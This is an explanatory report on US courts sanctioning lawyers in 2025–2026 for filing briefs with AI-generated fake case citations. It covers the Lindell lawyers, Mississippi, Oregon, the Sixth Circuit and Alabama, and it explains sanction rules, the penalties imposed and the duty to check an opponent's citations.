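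Neither side caught the other's false citations. Lawyers who do not look up their own authorities are unlikely to look up their opponent's. Williams also insisted that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for that, but if she was right, it may help explain why her opponent didn't catch them, since lawyers have little reason to look up a case cited for a rule that both sides accept.

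On 8 June 2026 Aycock found that Williams and Wilson had both acted in bad faith. She fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500, removed them from the case and barred them from appearing in her district for two years. She also disqualified the local lawyers and fined them $1,000 each for carelessness. She sent her order to the bar authorities in three states. She had already cancelled the trial, set for March, and the two clients now had 60 days to find new lawyers. Wilson told the Mississippi Free Press, in *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026), that she thought a review by the bar would be fair. By then Wilson had cited non-existent authorities again, in a Louisiana bankruptcy case, two months after apologizing to Aycock.

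Other judges have treated local counsel more leniently. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

### Proving that a case does not exist

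When the lawyers miss a false citation, the judge may still find it. Judges and the law clerks who help them with research look up authorities because they need them to decide the case. In Indianapolis, the magistrate judge found a non-existent case while ruling on the motion in less time than Sture had been given to write his brief.

Confirming that a case exists usually takes one search. Showing that it does not exist takes longer, because a search can also fail if the lawyer mistyped a number or the database is incomplete, so the judge has to check each part of the citation separately. Sture's brief cited *Perry v. City of Indianapolis*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the same Indiana court, for a rule about discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The magistrate judge traced each part of the citation as follows.

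| Part of the citation | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| *Perry v. City of Indianapolis* | Cases with these parties exist, but none has an opinion about discovery on Westlaw |
| No. 1:18-cv-02173 | A real case number, but the case involved neither Perry nor the city |
| JRS-DLP | The initials of two real judges, neither of whom ever had that case |
| 2019 WL 2088435 | The Westlaw number of *Rehal v. Weinstein*, a New York decision on another subject |
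| May 13, 2019 | The real date of the *Rehal* decision |

A typing error could explain one wrong detail in a citation, but is unlikely to explain several together. The second citation, *Berg v. Symons*, gave a Minnesota court and page 1215. A real case of that name begins on page 525 of the same volume, but it is from Texas and does not discuss when a party must disclose tax returns, the subject on which the brief quoted it. Sture's brief contained other citation mistakes, but the judge left them out of his recommendation because sloppiness could explain them.

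A judge can shift much of this work to the lawyers who cited the case. In her *Order to Show Cause* (2025), Aycock told each side's lawyers to bring two copies of every decision she could not find. Both sides then admitted that the citations came from AI and had not been verified. The court still has to compare any copy with an official source, because lawyers may produce fake decisions, as they did in *Mata* with text that ChatGPT had written.

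Judges miss false citations too. In a California dispute between former partners Leslie Ann Munoz and Joan Pablo Torres Campos over custody of a pet dog, Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres's lawyer replied without questioning them and later wrote a proposed order, a draft ruling for the judge to sign, that cited them as real. The trial court adopted the order. According to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, Torres appealed because the trial court had relied on fake cases. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had failed to object to the citations and had put them in the order.

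### The duty to check an opponent's citations

The dog case is part of a trend that April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University School of Law, has tracked since September 2025. That month, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, another California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations. It also found the appeal frivolous, which might have entitled the other side to its legal fees. But the court refused to award them because the other side's lawyers had not reported the fakes and seemed to have learned of them only from the court's order to show cause.

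In November 2025 a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer in *Nuvola v. Wright* had not checked his opponent's citations. The judge wrote that courts should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases, and that answering an argument includes doing a basic check of the cases behind it. The court did not sanction the lawyer because he had cited no false cases himself. The federal appeals court in Chicago and the federal court for northern Mississippi have also criticized lawyers for missing an opponent's fake citations.

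Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". Rule 11 and the professional rule against false statements to a court cover what a lawyer signs or says, and a lawyer who misses an opponent's fake case has not certified anything false. Checking an opponent's citations also takes time, and the client who pays for it has done nothing wrong.

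Dawson bases the duty on what lawyers owe their own clients. A lawyer who reads the cases an opponent relies on, as a good advocate should, will discover any that do not exist. Wilkinson partly agrees. He said lawyers used to look up an opponent's citation only if something about it seemed off, and that judges now expect more. He also thinks a court disappointed by a lawyer's lack of diligence may refuse that lawyer's request.

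The decisions so far have not gone as far as Wilkinson fears. The Minneapolis court only criticized the lawyer, and the *Noland* court withheld money without imposing a penalty. Torres lost his argument partly because his lawyer had put the fake cases in her own document, which she had a duty to check under any view. His case is still the most troubling of the three because he suffered for his lawyer's mistake.

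Courts can also encourage checking by ordering lawyers who file false AI citations to pay the lawyers who uncover them. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered one such payment of nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The lawyers who did the checking still had to spend the time first, and the judge noted that the sanctioned lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

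## American sanction rules and the fine on Mike Lindell's lawyers

Whether a judge can make a lawyer pay the other side's fees, as that New York judge did, depends on which legal power the judge uses and how much fault the judge finds. Federal courts have four main powers over a lawyer who files a false citation, and the state that licensed the lawyer has a fifth.

| Source of power | Fault required | What can follow |
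|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Failure to make a reasonable check | A fine paid to the court, a reprimand or, if the opponent asked for sanctions, the opponent's legal fees |
| Inherent power of the court | Usually bad faith | The opponent's fees, removal from the case, dismissal of the claim |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Unreasonable and vexatious conduct that drags out the case | The extra costs and fees, which the lawyer pays personally |
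| Appellate Rules 38 and 46 | A frivolous appeal, or conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar | Damages and up to double costs, suspension from the court |
| State conduct rules | Incompetence or lack of diligence; for false statements to a court, knowledge | Reprimand, suspension or loss of the license |

### How Rule 11 works

Rule 11 is the easiest of these to apply because a judge usually need not decide what the lawyer was thinking. Anyone who presents a document to a federal trial court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Judge Castel reasoned in *Mata* that a fake decision is not existing law. An honest belief that the cases are real is no defense if a reasonable lawyer would have looked them up. In his *Order* (2025) in *Pelishek v. City of Sheboygan*,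 Magistrate Judge William Duffin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin quoted an appeals court's view that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist.

The procedure depends on who raises the problem. An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the lawyer the proposed motion and wait 21 days, a grace period called the safe harbor. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the filing in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion with the court. A judge who finds the problem can instead issue an order to show cause. There is no grace period in that case, but the judge must describe the conduct and let the lawyer respond.

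A judge who acts without a motion can order a fine payable to the court, but cannot use Rule 11 to award the opponent's legal fees. The federal appeals court in New York also requires a judge who acts without a motion to find bad faith, because the lawyer gets no chance to withdraw the filing. That is why Castel looked so closely at what Schwartz and LoDuca knew. Duffin in Wisconsin and Judge Nina Wang in Colorado asked only whether the lawyers before them had acted reasonably.

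The deterrence limit that kept the *Mata* penalty small applies to every Rule 11 sanction. The committee that drafted the current version of the rule suggested that judges consider, among other factors, whether the lawyer acted deliberately, whether the conduct was part of a pattern, whether the lawyer had behaved similarly in other cases, how much time and expense the conduct added, and how large a sum would deter someone with the lawyer's resources. A law firm normally shares liability for a violation by one of its lawyers. A judge cannot fine a client for the legal arguments in a filing if the client has a lawyer.

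### The other powers

Federal courts have inherent power to protect their own proceedings. They can use it to sanction conduct outside the filings, such as lying at a hearing, and to award fees without waiting for a motion. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, a lawyer filed several documents with fabricated citations. The federal court in southern Alabama decided that this went beyond recklessness and amounted to bad faith, according to the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). The court used both its inherent power and Rule 11 to make him pay the other side's fees.

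Section 1927 is narrower, covering only the extra expense that a lawyer causes by multiplying the proceedings unreasonably and vexatiously. Appeals courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. In January 2025 Duffin refused to apply the statute to Jennifer DeMaster, who represented the plaintiff in *Pelishek* and whom Wang later fined in the Lindell case. He found her conduct unreasonable but attributed it to inexperience or incompetence. Incompetence that doesn't meet the section 1927 standard can still violate Rule 11.

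Rule 11 applies only in trial courts. Appeals courts have their own rules against frivolous appeals and misconduct, and they have used them in different ways. The Denver Gazette's *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five neighboring states, ordered Kusmin Linda Amarsingh to pay Frontier Airlines $1,000. Amarsingh, a lawyer who was suing the airline on her own behalf, had cited seven cases invented by ChatGPT. Frontier's lawyers had mentioned only in passing that they could not find several of them. She admitted what she had done and apologized, and the judges declined to dismiss her appeal. But they called her failure to check the citations reckless and sent their order to the regulators in Maryland, where she is licensed.

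Rashonna Moore, a self-represented litigant, fared worse. In its *Order and Judgment* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her employment claims and, as an alternative ground, dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing AI. She would have lost anyway, so the sanction made little difference to the outcome of that appeal. According to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026), a new Tenth Circuit rule on verifying citations will, from the start of 2027, allow judges to treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, affirm or dismiss the appeal, and impose fines and fees.

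Federal judges can bar a lawyer from their own courts, but only the state that issued a license can take it away. State conduct rules follow a common model, in which Rules 1.1 and 1.3 require competence and diligence, so a lawyer can break them through carelessness alone. Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court or fail to correct one. A lawyer who cites a fake case in a filing without checking it may not have broken Rule 3.3 yet, but is much more likely to break it by staying silent after learning the case is fake.

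### The brief in Coomer v. Lindell

Eric Coomer, a former executive of the voting machine company Dominion Voting Systems, sued Mike Lindell, MyPillow and Lindell's media platform, FrankSpeech, in 2022 over accusations that Coomer had helped rig the 2020 presidential election. On 10 February 2025, as the trial approached, Coomer filed a motion *in limine*, asking Wang to keep certain evidence from the jury. The defendants filed their opposition on 25 February. Christopher Kachouroff, their lead lawyer, and DeMaster signed it.

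At a pretrial hearing on 21 April 2025, after Kachouroff had argued against the motion, Wang asked him to address nearly thirty defective citations she had found in his brief. In her order to show cause of 23 April, she described misquotations, legal principles that did not appear in the cited decisions, real cases credited to the wrong court and cases that did not exist.

One of the non-existent cases was *Perkins v. Federal Fruit & Produce Co.*, 945 F.3d 1242, supposedly a 2019 Tenth Circuit decision. The brief cited it to show that a court could admit evidence of a plaintiff's earlier emotional difficulties. A real *Perkins* case has the same parties, but a Colorado trial court decided it in 2013, its citation is 945 F. Supp. 2d 1225, and it does not support that point. The citation in the brief leads to a Ninth Circuit case about fraud against the government. Other errors made real decisions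 look more authoritative than they were. The brief attributed *United States v. Hassan*, a Fourth Circuit decision that does not bind Wang, to the Tenth Circuit, whose published decisions she must follow.

Kachouroff said that he might have paraphrased a decision and put quotation marks around it by mistake, that he had given the citation check to someone else, later identified as DeMaster, and that the document might be a draft. Finally, Wang asked him directly whether generative AI had produced the document. He replied that he had written a draft himself and "then we ran it through AI". When she asked whether he had checked the citations afterwards, he said, "I personally did not check it", and accepted responsibility. He agreed that he had known Rule 11 still applied.

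Two days later Wang ordered the lawyers to explain why she should not sanction them, Kachouroff's firm and their clients, and why she should not refer the lawyers for professional discipline. They had to explain under penalty of perjury how they had prepared the brief, including whether their clients had approved the use of AI. She also told them to certify that Lindell had personally received a copy of her order.

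### The wrong-draft explanation

The lawyers replied on 25 April that they had filed the wrong document. They said Kachouroff was on a family vacation in Mexico with limited internet access when the brief was due, and DeMaster mistakenly filed an older draft instead of the one they had corrected together. They attached what they called the correct version and asked to substitute it. The ABA Journal's *Vacation, mistaken filing led to order to show cause* reports that Kachouroff also said he used AI to analyze the structure and logic of arguments, never to find cases, and always verified his citations. He complained that Wang had unfairly questioned him in detail about a document that plainly confused him.

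In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order* of 7 July 2025, Wang compared the drafts she had obtained and traced the filed brief to a Word file labelled "final revisions". DeMaster had emailed Kachouroff a file with that label at 5:08 p.m. on 24 February, the day before filing, along with a Westlaw report on its citations. Kachouroff had sworn that he printed the drafts and closely reviewed the final version. But the emailed file was substantially the same as the filed brief and cited the same three non-existent cases, so if he reviewed that file, he missed them.

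Wang found no email from February in which either lawyer sent the other the "correct" version. According to notes attached to a marked-up copy, the work on it took place on 24 and 25 April, after her order to show cause. She assumed that the lawyers would call this a typing error. The first page also named the court as "the District of Cite District", although the supposedly older drafts had correctly named the District of Colorado. The text referred to "Dr. Coomer", where the February drafts had "Mr. Coomer". At the April hearing, Kachouroff had objected to the title "Dr." as improperly boosting the plaintiff's credibility.

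The replacement also contained errors, but they reveal little about when the lawyers wrote it. It still had a misquotation and a misdescribed case that Wang had not mentioned at the hearing, which might suggest that they wrote it afterwards from her list of errors. However, it also kept some errors that she did mention, including the false attribution of *Hassan* to the Tenth Circuit. The errors are much better evidence that nobody had carefully checked the replacement, while the lawyers' defense relied mainly on the claim that someone had. The Westlaw report could not support that claim, because DeMaster had run it on the "final revisions" file.

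The two sworn accounts also conflicted. Kachouroff said that he and DeMaster had not relied on AI for legal research. DeMaster said that Kachouroff had told her before the filing that some citations probably came from AI drafts, and that they had both doubted the citations were reliable. Neither explained how non-existent cases had got into any draft without AI or gross carelessness.

Finally, Kachouroff argued that the brief departed from his usual practice. Wang pointed out that a week after her order to show cause, he and DeMaster had filed corrections in *Pelishek*, a Wisconsin case where their briefs had also cited non-existent cases. Kachouroff told the ABA Journal, in *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned for fake case citations*, that he had found those errors by rechecking his other briefs and should not be faulted for correcting them. That is a fair point, since courts want lawyers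 to correct false citations without being told to, but the Wisconsin errors still undermine his claim that the Colorado brief was exceptional.

Duffin later noticed another problem with the explanation the lawyers gave in Colorado, which was that it made their conduct in Wisconsin look worse. If it was true, both lawyers had known by 25 February that their use of AI was producing fake cases. Yet about a week later they filed a brief in Wisconsin, apparently without verifying all the citations.

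The contradictions and lack of supporting evidence left Wang unpersuaded by the lawyers' story. She did not find that they had made it up. Under Rule 11, it was enough that they had acted unreasonably in certifying the brief.

### The sanction of 7 July 2025

Wang ordered Kachouroff and his firm, McSweeney Cynkar & Kachouroff, to pay $3,000 jointly and severally, so the court could collect the whole sum from either. She ordered DeMaster to pay a separate $3,000. The $6,000 total was due to the court by 4 August. None of it went to Coomer because Wang had acted on her own initiative.

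She called this "the least severe sanction adequate to deter and punish defense counsel in this instance". The wording follows the legal test for Rule 11 penalties in a 1990 Tenth Circuit decision. To set the amount, she compared the fines in three earlier cases. A lawyer in Wyoming had paid $3,000, the *Mata* lawyers $5,000 jointly, and a lawyer in Indiana $6,000 for three briefs with AI-generated citations. Such comparisons make fines somewhat more consistent for lawyers, but they also tie new fines to earlier ones that were small.

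Wang did not penalize Lindell or his companies. Kachouroff had confirmed that he never told them about the AI tools he used, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Wang also did not refer either lawyer for discipline, although she had raised the possibility in April.

Kachouroff told the ABA Journal that he would appeal and that he deserved an admonishment at most. In orders issued in 2026, Wang still treated the fines as standing.

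### The Wisconsin fines

*Pelishek* was a civil rights and employment case against the city of Sheboygan. Duffin had criticized errors or sloppiness by the plaintiff's lawyers in every decision he issued. In July 2025 he found that they had misrepresented court decisions, the evidence and their own proposed findings of fact. The city asked him to dismiss the case as a sanction.

Kachouroff said that DeMaster had written the documents and that all the errors were hers. DeMaster said that she was inexperienced. Duffin summarized her position as "not dishonest but merely incompetent" and largely accepted it, but thought that inexperience explained only the first mistakes. DeMaster had run her briefs through Westlaw's Quick Check, an automated citation checker, which she said had missed misquotations and a non-existent case. Even a beginner who knew that should have realized that she had to check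 every citation by hand. Instead, the lawyers corrected some errors and filed amended briefs that contained others. Kachouroff signed the amended briefs after giving them what he called "a brief gloss" to make sure that the cases existed, but he had not checked whether the cases supported the arguments.

On 18 September 2025 Duffin fined DeMaster $4,000 and Kachouroff $500, with the firm jointly liable for Kachouroff's share. He took the Colorado fines as his starting point. The Wisconsin briefs had fewer false statements of law but many false statements of fact, and he thought the conduct could easily be considered worse. He acknowledged that $4,000 was arguably low and that a much higher fine would also have been reasonable. But he wrote that his public criticism would help deter misconduct and that DeMaster's money would be better spent on courses in legal research and writing. He declined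 to dismiss the case, finding dismissal unnecessary and too harsh because DeMaster had begun to address her inexperience by bringing in Kachouroff and enrolling in courses. He recognized that dismissal would also hurt the client, Chad Pelishek, but noted that Pelishek had kept DeMaster despite ample warnings.

The UIC Law Library counts errors by the pair in three district courts, but names only the Colorado case.

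### The second Colorado fine

After a jury awarded Coomer about $2.3 million in June 2025, the parties argued about the punitive part of the award. FrankSpeech's brief, which Kachouroff and DeMaster signed, opened by citing *Capital Solutions v. Konica Minolta*, 695 F. Supp. 2d 1149, as a Tenth Circuit decision. The case is a real 2010 decision of a federal trial court in Kansas, so the brief misattributed it rather than fabricating it. The Gazette's *Federal judge proposes sanctions against Mike Lindell’s lawyers for continued fake citations* (2026) wrongly reported that the case did not exist.

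The mistake was visible in the citation itself, because "F. Supp. 2d" is the second series of the Federal Supplement, which publishes trial court decisions. Wang expected any lawyer to know that. The brief also misdescribed the ruling. The Kansas court had decided that a jury should set the amount of punitive damages, but the brief cited the decision to show that a judge could not change the amount afterwards.

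In an order of 25 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) again demanded an explanation. Wang wrote that her earlier warnings and sanctions seemed to have had "little, if any, remedial impact". She proposed a "graduated" penalty of $5,000, imposed jointly on Kachouroff, DeMaster and FrankSpeech, and again raised the possibility of referrals to the state bars. DeMaster had left the case in December 2025 but was included because she had signed the brief.

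Kachouroff admitted the error but called it minor. He said that he had checked the citations and used no AI except Westlaw, and that the legal principle was sound. Wang doubted that a person had made the mistake, because the brief named the wrong court twice in one sentence and his first brief had also attributed *Hassan* and another real case to the wrong courts. She also disagreed about the principle, because the Supreme Court had held that the amount of punitive damages is not really a fact tried by a jury, so the constitutional clause he relied on did not protect that amount from review.

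Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* reports that Wang fined him $5,000 on 7 May 2026. She decided against referring him to the Virginia bar because he had told her that health problems were ending his trial work. He still had limited duties as local counsel in one other case. According to an unsigned summary, *Judge Fines Lindell Lawyer $5K for 2nd False Case Citation*, she did not penalize DeMaster, Lindell or Lindell's media company.

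### Why a modest fine became the standard example

The fine drew attention largely because of the client. Lindell was already famous for his claims about the 2020 election, and news organizations that would have ignored two unknown lawyers covered the fine the week Wang imposed it. Such cases were also becoming more common, which gave reporters a new trend to describe. In NPR's *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* (2025), published that week, Damien Charlotin said that he had seen very few cases before April and that new ones now appeared every day. He had 206 in his database.

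The order is also unusually easy to use as a lesson because it reproduces the exchange in which Kachouroff admitted that he had not checked the citations, and shows step by step how the judge tested an excuse against file names and emails. Maura Grossman, who teaches at the University of Waterloo and Osgoode Hall Law School, told NPR that the fines were "reasonably light" given that these lawyers were sophisticated enough to know better. She advised others in their position to admit the mistake at once. Steve Zansberg, a First Amendment lawyer in Denver, told Westword in *Mike Lindell’s Attorneys Fined for Using AI During Defamation Trial* that the real punishment was "public ignominy" rather than the fine.

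The Lindell fine became a benchmark for other judges. Duffin used it that way within weeks, and the Delaware magistrate judge who spared local counsel also set sanctions of $3,000, Law360 reported.

The later errors also made the case an example of failed deterrence, though some are stronger evidence of that than others. The original Wisconsin briefs date from March and April 2025, before Wang had fined anyone, so they are not evidence that her fines failed. The *Capital Solutions* brief is, at least for Kachouroff, because he signed it after paying, or owing, $3,000 for the same kind of mistake in front of the same judge.

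## How American penalties grew in 2026

No single fine on Lindell's lawyers exceeded $5,000. In March 2026 several federal courts ordered lawyers to pay ten or twenty times as much, but most of that money was for their opponents' legal fees. The size of a fee award depends mainly on how many hours the other side's lawyers worked and what they charged, whereas a judge sets a fine to punish and deter.

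| Case | Fines, paid to the court | Fees, paid to opponents | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | $15,500 | $94,704 | Claims dismissed permanently |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit | $15,000 from each of two lawyers | All fees for three appeals, plus double costs | Referral to the court's chief judge |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, northern Alabama | None reported | $47,057 | Reprimand, removal from the case, three-month suspension from that court, bar referral |
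| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, southern Alabama | None reported | $55,597 | Reprimand, bar referral |

### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

Ann Wisnovsky owned a winery in southern Oregon and ran it with her younger sons, Mark and Michael. In 2021 their sister, Joanne Couvrette, sued them for $12.6 million, accusing them of manipulating their mother over the inheritance. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer whose son was dating Couvrette's daughter, represented Couvrette for free. Timothy Murphy, a Portland lawyer, acted as local counsel. *A Family Feud at an Oregon Winery Turns to Vinegar* (Groce, 2026) summarizes a New York Times account of the dispute.

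In 2025 Brigandi filed three summary judgment briefs that cited non-existent cases. The first, on 31 January, cited two, and the second, on 4 April, cited seven more. Also on 4 April, the brothers' lawyers pointed out the first two and suggested that AI had hallucinated them, according to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), which works from the court's orders. Brigandi filed the third brief after this warning, on 2 May. It cited another six non-existent cases and contained eight invented quotations, seven attributed to real cases and one to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law.

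His attempts at correction made matters worse. In late April he filed a notice that did not explain the two fake cases or change the passages that relied on them. When the brothers' lawyers sent him a proposed sanctions motion, he replied that his clients would not agree to it and that he would answer any motion with a notice of corrections. He then filed amended briefs that removed the fake cases and quotations but kept the statements of law they had supported, without citing any authority for them. In one place he kept the words of an invented quotation and removed only the quotation marks. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

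Clarke imposed the penalties in two orders. On 12 December 2025 he struck the briefs, fined Brigandi $15,500 and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again. He also held that the brothers could recover the legal fees the violations had caused. On 23 March 2026 he set those fees at $94,704.38 and divided them between the two lawyers. The UIC Law Library cites a third opinion in the case, dated 30 March, but that opinion decided a counterclaim for breach of contract in the brothers' favor.

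He calculated the fine from a price list that the Oregon Court of Appeals had adopted nine days before his first order. Lagesen (2025), in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, described a brief "littered with fabricated cases", and her court charged the lawyer $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. Mealey's *Oregon Appeals Court Sanctions Attorney Over Fake Cites, Quotes* (2025) reports that this came to $2,000 for two citations and one quotation. For Brigandi the sum was

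15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

Clarke did not charge for three other invented quotations, which the briefs attributed to cases that were themselves fake.

He doubted that the fine alone would deter anyone. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer who knows that a fake case costs $500 might decide that letting a chatbot do the research is worth the risk. Adding the opponent's fees makes the total penalty harder to predict, because a lawyer can't know in advance how much the other side will spend.

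Brigandi had to pay 85% of the fees, or $80,498.72, and Murphy the other 15%, or $14,205.66. With the $15,500 fine, the total came to $110,204.38. NPR reported a figure of $109,700 for an Oregon lawyer, which appears to be the same total with the fine rounded down to $15,000. However, two lawyers share that total, and Brigandi, the California lawyer, owes most of it.

Murphy had not signed the briefs. He skimmed the first one three days after Brigandi filed it and did not review the others. The court's local rules require local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in a case, and Clarke found that Murphy had deliberately chosen not to. Clarke added that the rule does not ordinarily require local counsel to verify the lead lawyer's citations. That is a lighter duty than the one Judge Aycock enforced in Mississippi, but Murphy's share of the fees was about 14 times the $1,000 she fined each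 local lawyer.

Brigandi spent July 2025 in the hospital, and his doctor later said that severe kidney disease had impaired his thinking in the months before. Clarke did not question the doctor's credibility but gave the statement limited weight because it came late and did not explain Brigandi's later conduct. By 12 June 2026 Brigandi had not paid the fine, and the court ordered him to explain why it should not hold him in contempt. In July he asked the court to dismiss the sanctions order and said he had never used AI. The plaintiffs have appealed the ruling on the counterclaim.

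### What candor is worth

The Oregon Court of Appeals considered almost the same number of false citations five days before Clarke's second order. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, a brief contained at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026). The minimum fine under the *Ringo* schedule was $16,500, but the court imposed $10,000. It credited the lawyer for a detailed explanation and new office procedures, and he had also responded before the schedule was announced.

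In ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*, the lawyer, Ghiorso, says his office used AI only to outline the arguments. He says that when his staff found few supporting cases on Westlaw and Lexis, they searched the web and copied citations from what looked like genuine legal analysis. His explanation was specific enough for the court to retrace the error.

A prompt admission can avoid a penalty altogether when there are few errors. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, another case in Oregon's federal court, a law firm cited two fake cases in a brief. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the firm satisfied the judge by promptly admitting the problem and taking its own steps to correct it. Making amends can still be expensive. Gordon Rees, a large national firm, voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees over hallucinated cases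 in an Alabama bankruptcy. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that the judge then declined to sanction the firm but reprimanded the lawyer.

On 3 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended counsel in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practicing before it for six months. It said the penalty was severe because counsel had repeatedly lacked candor. In a passage quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the judges wrote that there is "no upside" to denying the use of AI or passing off a hallucination as a typing error. They also said that a lawyer who replaces a fake case with a real one must disclose that the first was a hallucination. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February that a lawyer it had ordered to pay $2,500 would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

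These cases cannot show how much an apology lowers a fine, because the firm in *Green Building* had far fewer fabrications to confess than Brigandi did, and Ghiorso's were all in one brief. But judges repeatedly name candor as a reason for the sanctions they choose.

Admitting to fabricated citations does not help much if the admission contains new ones. On 15 April 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court ordered the people behind a petition to confirm each of their citations under penalty of perjury. They replied the next day and acknowledged several fabrications, according to the court's *Witkins v. McGreevy* (2026). The reply, filed within 12 hours of the order, cited at least four more nonexistent cases, and the court dismissed the petition, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

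### Whiting v. City of Athens

The lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli openly defied the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan. They had filed three appeals arising from lawsuits over a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Bush (2026) counted more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, excluding possible typing errors. One brief cited a fake published version of *Jones v. Hamilton County* as holding that people without lawyers can't be sanctioned under section 1927, but the real *Jones* upheld such a sanction. The same brief also stated that the trial court had given no warning of sanctions, although the city had filed a motion asking for them.

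The judges ordered both lawyers to supply copies of every authority, say who had written the briefs and whether AI was involved, and explain how they had checked the citations. Irion and Egli did none of this. They replied that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it, and accused the judges of harassing them.

On 13 March 2026 the court fined each of them $15,000. Bush said the amount was justified because the misconduct ran through three appeals and the steady stream of similar cases showed that smaller fines had been inadequate. He also listed what made this case worse than others. The lawyers misbehaved again while appealing earlier sanctions. Courts had already disciplined both for dishonesty, and a federal trial court had suspended Irion for five years while he and Egli were still briefing these appeals. They also refused to answer the judges' questions and included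 insults in their replies.

Appellate Rule 38 let the court award the opponents' fees and double costs but not impose fines, so the court based the fines on its inherent power and found bad faith. Courts often limit a fee award to the extra work the misconduct caused. Here the false statements were so widespread that the judges treated the appeals as entirely frivolous and awarded all the fees.

The Sixth Circuit left the exact amount to be decided later, and accounts of it differ. The UIC Law Library puts the fees at more than $30,000. Adding the fines brings the total to a little over $60,000 before costs. Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026) puts the total above $100,000. Vaquill AI found no US penalty larger than the one in *Couvrette* in Charlotin's database as of October 2026.

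### Two Alabama rulings on 31 March

In *Rivera v. Triad Properties Corporation*, the false citations mattered less than what the lawyer said about them. Joshua Watkins represented a supermarket and its owner. Just before midnight on 2 May 2025, he twice filed a copy of his opponents' motion instead of his response. He filed the response itself at 12:01 a.m. It attributed a Florida securities case to a court in Utah, quoted words that do not appear in the cited decision, and cited a case that the defendants could not find. At 4:28 a.m. he emailed the judge's staff a "correct" version with several citations removed or changed.

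Watkins told Judge Anna Manasco that he had verified every citation. At various times he also blamed a computer error, the court's staff and the other side's lawyers. He said he had kept his clients fully informed, but Manasco believed Dulce Rivera, who said he had not told her how his use of AI was affecting her family's case. A state court had raised a similar problem with his work during the same period. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) quotes Manasco's finding that his conduct was "tantamount to bad faith".

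She ordered his former firm, Burrill Watkins, to pay one group of defendants $11,453, and ordered Watkins and the firm to jointly pay another group $35,603.90. The firm said it had not known about the misuse. But it paid for the AI tools and encouraged its lawyers to use them, and it could not explain how it had enforced any policy on using them responsibly.

Manasco had already written in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a July 2025 order of the Northern District of Alabama, that reprimands and modest fines were insufficient deterrents and have little effect when the client keeps the lawyer anyway. To reach people who might act on her reprimand in *Rivera*, she required Watkins and the firm to send the order to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every case they had pending.

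*Heimkes* gives the clearest measure of how much work false citations make for other people. The defendant's lawyers and paralegals spent 218.9 hours dealing with Franklin Eaton's misstatements of law, and the $55,597 award works out at about $254 an hour. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026), Judge Terry Moorer thought the hours reasonable because his own staff had spent a similar amount of time checking citations and drafting orders, though nobody reimbursed the court for that time.

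Eaton had two chances to correct the errors and never dealt with all of them. Moorer also had complaints unrelated to citations, including that Eaton stretched a two-day trial presentation to about 12 days. He called the false citations "the final straw" and recommended that the Alabama bar find Eaton incompetent to practice. The referral therefore reflects years of poor work, although the fee award covers only the misstatements of law.

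### The Nebraska cases
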